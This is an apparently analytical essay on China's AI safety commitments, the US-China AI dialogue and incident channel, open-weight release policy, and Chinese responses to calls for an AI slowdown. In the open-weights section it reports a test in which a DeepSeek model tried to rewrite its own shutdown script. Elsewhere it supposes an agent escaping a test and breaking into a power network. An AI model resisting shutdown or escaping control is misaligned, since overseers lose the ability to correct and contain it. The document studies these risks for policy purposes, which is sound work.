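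On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge organised by an industry alliance that works closely with the think tank CAICT. The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, so the pledge covers far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments do. The companies agreed to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their software and hardware, allow more outside oversight and do research on frontier safety. They didn't promise to stop development at any risk threshold. Concordia AI considers this the main difference from the Seoul commitments, which put more weight on thresholds.

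CAICT tried to check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. It asked them for details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and what data they used in evaluations. In July it published short summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them generic and uninformative about individual firms. The summaries don't show, for example, how many people work on safety at DeepSeek or whether a test there has ever delayed a model.

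CAICT and the alliance also revised the pledge that month. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on taking part in international safety discussions, and five signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. The sixth commitment still covers research but now also covers misuse in high-risk situations. It no longer refers to agents and robots, and it does not define "frontier" risks.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul-style framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which published a guide for developers in July 2025. The guide sets red lines and early-warning thresholds for cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. In a technical report, the two organisations tested 18 leading models against them. Zhipu could therefore have adopted a method developed in China within months of missing its deadline.

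Chinese developers' safety practices in 2026 look better than their written commitments, but the staged release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi's restrictions on cyberattacks mostly guard against misuse. This fits a wider trend. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, in its own monitoring of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### From Beijing to the White House

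After the Lima statement, China and the United States held no formal talks on AI risk for about a year and a half, until Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The Standard quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirming that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence".

The two governments did not publicly agree on the purpose of the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as terrorists. The Chinese announcement did not specify their scope. According to the Institute for Peace and Diplomacy (2026), when reporters asked Trump whether the "guardrails" under discussion covered biological, nuclear or cyber risks, he nodded and said "Could be, yeah". The institute argues that both sides have reasons to keep the matter vague. The Wire China cites American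 press reports of three planned topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools. The first would include loss of control, but neither government confirmed the list.

Before the summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he called for narrow talks combined with heavy pressure through export controls. What has happened since neither refutes nor confirms his prediction, because China has agreed only to talk, which requires little of it, and neither government has published a proposal that would have required a concession from China. Bessent's own reason for talking was that "we are in the lead", a remark that ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* highlights. On that reasoning, American interest in the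 talks could fade if that lead shrank.

Bessent expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. The commerce ministry announced that the first session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This was a change from 2024, when the foreign ministry led for China. The trade talks have senior negotiators and a regular timetable, which the Geneva talks lacked. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and China could easily come to treat cooperation on safety as something to trade for chips.

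Xi then made a state visit to the United States on 23–25 September. The Chinese government's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the AI dialogue as its seventh item, with a further exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly the same terms, so both governments have put this promise in writing, as they did with the one in Lima. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

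A more serious gap is that nobody has defined an incident. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory escaped from a test and broke into an American power company's network, the Americans would see an attack coming from China. If the Chinese side promptly told them that the agent had escaped and what it was likely to do next, that could prevent a dangerous mistake, but it would also mean admitting that a Chinese company had lost control of a system. The published terms don't oblige anybody to give that warning. They also don't settle whether a smaller case, such as Kimi K3's behaviour in the British government's test, would count as an incident.

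China's revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks that require monitoring, which gives the country some of the domestic preparation it needs for an AI emergency. It is less certain that China would answer a call from another government during a crisis. Its defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it was still unfinished at that point.

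### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's usual wording, and Xinhua attributes it only to him, not to both leaders. The account does not mention military decisions or the round of dialogue due that month.

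The American account came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview. He later described the agreement more narrowly, as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first version of the agreement but not the second, as long as a general had ordered the battle.

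Neither government included the agreement Bessent described in any written statement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent may well have summarized the conversation fairly, since "under human control" could easily cover weapons. But a Chinese diplomat could deny the promise without having to explain away a Chinese text, which exists for the Lima statement. For now it is safest to treat the agreement as one American official's description of what Xi accepted.

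Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. But in the same week, his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres.

### Which promises China makes, and whether others do better

China readily accepts broad principles alongside many other signatories, as at The Hague, Bletchley and Paris. It also accepts talks with the United States on equal terms, though these are easily interrupted. In July 2024 it suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. It has accepted very general language about its armed forces and a single sentence about nuclear weapons. It has not endorsed any foreign-led text on testing models or setting thresholds, though it has included shared testing in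 its own plan.

It's hard to know whether China objects to the content of the texts it declines or to who wrote them, because the more demanding ones have mostly come from the United States and its allies. China proposed mutually recognised tests in its own Action Plan, which suggests that authorship matters, but this evidence would be much stronger if China had carried out any of the plan. No government has yet offered China a treaty with harder commitments, such as inspections or a limit on training, so China hasn't refused one.

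Other powers have also declined some commitments. Britain and the United States refused to sign at Paris, and India did not join the military declarations of 2023 and 2024. The United States, like China, declined the military declaration at A Coruña. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In 2026, China's leader has asked for international safeguards more often than America's has.

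The American record depends heavily on who is president. Biden's government signed at Seoul and took part in the Bletchley agreement on testing. In 2024 it also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that China has not joined. The convention mainly protects human rights and democracy, and it exempts national security. No major power has accepted a legal limit on how capable a model its companies may build, or let foreign inspectors into those companies' laboratories.

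## Which further commitments does opinion in China favour or resist?

Public statements by Chinese officials, scholars and companies are the best guide to what the Chinese government might accept next, because there is no offer of harder commitments to judge by. The table lists possible commitments roughly in order of how much China would have to give up.

| Commitment | What China would give up | Public opinion in 2025 and 2026 |
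|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Almost nothing | Broad support, including from officials |
| Exchange of test methods | Some technical know-how | Foreign-policy scholars favour it if it goes both ways |
| Incident notification | Some secrecy | The same scholars favour it |
| Common red lines | Freedom to build or use certain systems | Support in principle, little agreement on details |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | Sole control over which tests count | Official support in principle, resistance to tests written by Americans |
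| Limits on releasing open weights | Influence abroad | Divided |
| Verified limits on training | Secrecy about chips and laboratories | Little discussion |
| A slowdown | Time, and perhaps the chance to catch up | Official hostility, wider scepticism, some private interest |

Many of the friendlier statements come from international meetings and English-language articles, where speakers and writers want foreigners to think well of China. Essays in Chinese journals are better evidence of the domestic debate, although their authors also have editors and careers to consider.

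### Principles, tests and incident reports

Chinese foreign-policy experts published many proposals around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Concordia AI collected several of them, noting that they help shape the debate but don't represent official policy.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She wanted the two countries to compare their safety evaluation methods, agree on terminology, run exercises based on AI emergencies and communicate about incidents. She worried, among other things, that one side might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

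Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France had already made a similar promise, so the main gain would be adding Russia. Sun also wanted China and the United States to work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. Because the statement is so narrow, such methods would probably be more valuable than extra signatures.

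Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges of incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but only if they were reciprocal. She said China would not accept being "folded passively into" review systems defined by the United States alone. She also wanted to limit cooperation to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, autonomous systems that escape control and the use of AI in nuclear command.

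Exchanging test methods also poses a technical problem. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan points out that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would often have to guess whether a technique was safe to share.

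Further commitments would also need agencies able to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless some agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. This applies to the incident channel the two governments agreed in September 2026, and would apply even more to a duty to use it.

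### Red lines and the World Internet Conference proposal

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is the fullest recent plan from a Chinese-organised forum. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and CAICT as well as academics who worry about extinction.

They observe that only a few countries take part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models, and propose a wider system centred on the United Nations. As AI Safety in China describes it, states would build consensus on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development" and jointly restrict AI in sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work. Shared tools and testing platforms would support early warnings, which could trigger the plan's emergency protocols.

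Halting experiments or deployment under those protocols would be a serious commitment, and would depend on who decides that a risk is catastrophic. If the decision went to the UN Security Council, China and the United States could each veto a finding against their own companies. An independent scientific panel would avoid the veto but would need access to unreleased models. The project continued in March, when more than 50 experts met to discuss the outline of another report, on understanding and jointly governing frontier risk (World Internet Conference, 2026).

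Sun considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and wanted China and the United States to agree on which uses were unacceptable.

The two countries could recognise each other's evaluations only if they tested for similar things. CAICT reported in November 2025 that Chinese and foreign safety tests use overlapping methods, but that foreign tests give more weight to frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A British regulator might therefore learn from a Chinese pass mainly that a model avoids banned political content. Writing the tests jointly would answer Cai's objection, but officials would still have to agree on a narrow subject, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons.

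### Would China limit open weights?

Publishing model weights has served China well. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* points out that Chinese models are now used around the world, which may make people who build on them view China more favourably. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* adds that open models help spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. It links them to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July 2026. An international limit on open weights would also hurt Chinese companies more than their American rivals, whose models are mostly closed.

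Tech Policy Press notes that officials had evidently not considered the risks of open models unacceptable by the time DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. But concern was growing. Sheehan and Singer saw more attention to the abuse of open models in Chinese standards documents in 2025, and by September 2026 Concordia AI was asking in a newsletter headline whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), presumably with stricter conditions for riskier models. Cai has warned that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter.

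DeepSeek then set its own conditions for releasing model weights. A 12-page summary of its risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, defends open weights as good for research, innovation and outside scrutiny. But a model that DeepSeek approves for its website or paid service will need separate approval before anyone can download it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the policy allows for restrictions on release.

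The separate approval makes sense given a test that Concordia AI reported about a week earlier. In that test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them. The 40 percent figure is more relevant to an open release, because people who download a model can run it without those guardrails.

Comparing a new model with existing ones is also reasonable, because publishing a model no stronger than others adds less risk. But if this is the only test, standards could slip as each company cites the last company's release. DeepSeek can also change its policy at any time. The policy shows that a leading Chinese developer will accept the idea of withholding weights, which was far from certain when Liang Wenfeng told investors that he expected to keep the most advanced models open. The government may still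 be unwilling to promise other countries that weights will be withheld.

### Limits on training

None of the experts in Concordia AI's May collection proposed a training cap that foreigners could verify. Andrew Yao and Fu Ying have signed calls for verifiable red lines, but those statements came from international dialogues and left open how to verify a limit on a training run.

Zhou Hui's Chinese-language essay proposing a "safety valve" is better evidence of domestic opinion, since it shows that at least one senior jurist accepts that the state might have to stop a laboratory's work. But he was arguing for a power that China would control, and giving foreigners a say over when to use it would be a much larger step.

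A limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, would affect plans that some companies are already discussing. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea".

### How Beijing answered the call for a slowdown

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but there was no official response until after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September.

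Amodei combined the proposal with demands aimed at China. He wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over "authoritarian regimes" allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's output. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance, as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports. *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". (Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) credits the phrase to Beijing in its headline, but a newspaper's insult is a weaker signal than a ministry's.)

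Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that officials were mostly reacting to the attack on China and had little to say about pacing itself. Much the same idea had provoked no official anger in June and July, which supports their argument. But Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, when officials had more reason to respond to anything about China and AI.

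Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Much of the coverage in Chinese technology and business media was factual. Sceptics doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, as many Americans did. In conversation, some influential members of the Chinese policy community expressed interest in pacing as one response to frontier risk. These conversations are the most encouraging evidence for supporters of a slowdown, but also the hardest to check, because people willing to discuss the subject with American researchers may not be typical.

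According to Lee, Trump wrote before the Washington talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Xi therefore didn't have to refuse a slowdown at the talks.

The argument resumed on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and clean up its training data. He also proposed that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the replies from a *South China Morning Post* report.

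Gao Wen, who had warned of catastrophe in 2021, said five years later that "development is paramount." He wanted to restrict only systems that could exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. This exception is broader than it sounds, because it covers much of what he had feared in 2021. It could also cover some of the self-improving systems that worry Amodei, so the two may disagree more about how many systems are dangerous than about which ones.

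Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and proposed regulating AI like civil aviation. The comparison does little to support the case against restraint, because airlines can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators have certified it. China has no equivalent requirement for frontier risk. Xue Lan, who chaired the panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If Xue is right, Gao's rule would be hard to apply, because regulators would have to identify the dangerous systems before anyone had observed dangerous behaviour.

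Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts Gather in Hong Kong to Discuss Global AI Governance", 2026), does not mention this disagreement. It quotes Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, on turning principles into clear laws, responsibilities and practical standards. The report is short, so the omission may mean little.

### The recurring objections

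The argument that failing to develop is itself a threat to security is strongest against a slowdown. It is much weaker against incident reports or shared tests, which take up little of a laboratory's time. Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang offered a reply to it at Davos in 2025, when he compared AI to driving on a highway, where a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. He was addressing foreigners, but Zhou makes a related argument at home, rejecting the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou adds that regulation would help China influence global rules. Neither argument addresses the view that safeguards don't work yet and development should therefore slow down.

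Export controls are the most concrete grievance. A former Biden official told ChinaTalk that China first gave American proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of the controls. Beijing changed its mind after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". It first appeared on the Chinese platform WeChat, so the argument wasn't aimed only at foreign readers.

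Sheehan replies that safety should not be part of a bargain over chips, because a country that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. This argument is convincing for testing and research but less so for a limit on training, because such a limit would probably be measured in chips, and Chinese negotiators could hardly discuss it without discussing who may buy them.

State media also point to how the United States treats its own AI companies. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, sets Amodei's appeal beside House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that AI companies can regulate themselves. Readers may well ask why China should restrain its companies if Washington won't restrain American ones. Sheehan himself writes that China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, though its binding rules still do little about frontier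 risk. But weak American regulation doesn't make a dangerous Chinese model safer. Another *Global Times* article for foreign readers, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), comes close to the same point in arguing that the winner of an AI race couldn't escape the risks either.

Many Chinese experts and officials also want AI to be governed through the United Nations. Cai insists that governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. But the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards an effective framework. Sun's nuclear proposal suggests how the two views could be combined, since China and the United States would agree on a text first and then take it to the United Nations.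 According to Brookings, the UN's Global Dialogue brought together all 193 member states. A meeting that large can give rules legitimacy, but it is badly suited to an emergency in which a model is already spreading.

The objection to foreign inspection mostly concerns chips. Under American rules of January 2026, certain chips bound for China must pass through the United States for testing, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. The Fudan researchers write that this arrangement raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that accepting it could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. American inspectors in a DeepSeek data centre would face a stronger form of the same objection.

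Reciprocal inspections, or inspectors from an international body, would address part of this objection, but not the worry about commercial and military secrets. There is some sympathy for verification in Chinese scholarship. In a Chinese journal in 2025, Xiao Xi of Jilin University listed the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of legally binding verification as a weakness of current governance. Such verification would concern laboratories handling germs, but the same principle applies to AI.

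### Promising signals, or safety in parallel?

Two American interpretations of this evidence appeared in July 2026, before the dispute over Amodei's essay. One, by MIRI, which wants an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, compiled statements by Chinese officials and scientists that it considers promising. It concludes that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on global governance since at least 2017. One of its stronger examples is a 2023 speech to the UN Security Council in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

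This has held up well as a claim about willingness to talk, since China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel that September. The compilation is much weaker evidence of support for the agreement MIRI wants. About two-thirds of its twelve entries record statements to foreign or international audiences, in settings such as Davos, the Security Council and a panel with an American senator. The officials endorse frameworks, warnings and human control, but none accepts foreign inspection or a limit on training. Zeng signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he can't commit the government. The November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, written in Chinese for Party readers, is better evidence of domestic concern than most of the list, but it didn't call for a slowdown.

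Sheehan describes a less demanding approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries share information about emerging threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities, and learn enough about each other's precautions to avoid assuming the worst. Binding agreements would be welcome but aren't necessary. The approach doesn't require trust either. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, American specialists can ask detailed questions to judge whether they have thought it through, although a good answer wouldn't guarantee that they will act.

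Events since July fit this reading better. The governments agreed to talk but not to slow down, and DeepSeek wrote a release policy with no treaty in place. The policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so a Chinese company could draw on work done in China for its own reasons.

Sheehan's approach works less well for precautions that are worth taking only if rivals take them too. A company that delays a powerful model alone may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer, because someone else can release a similar model. Sheehan concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient". Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes take this risk alone, but six weeks is a short time if nobody yet knows how to solve the problem.
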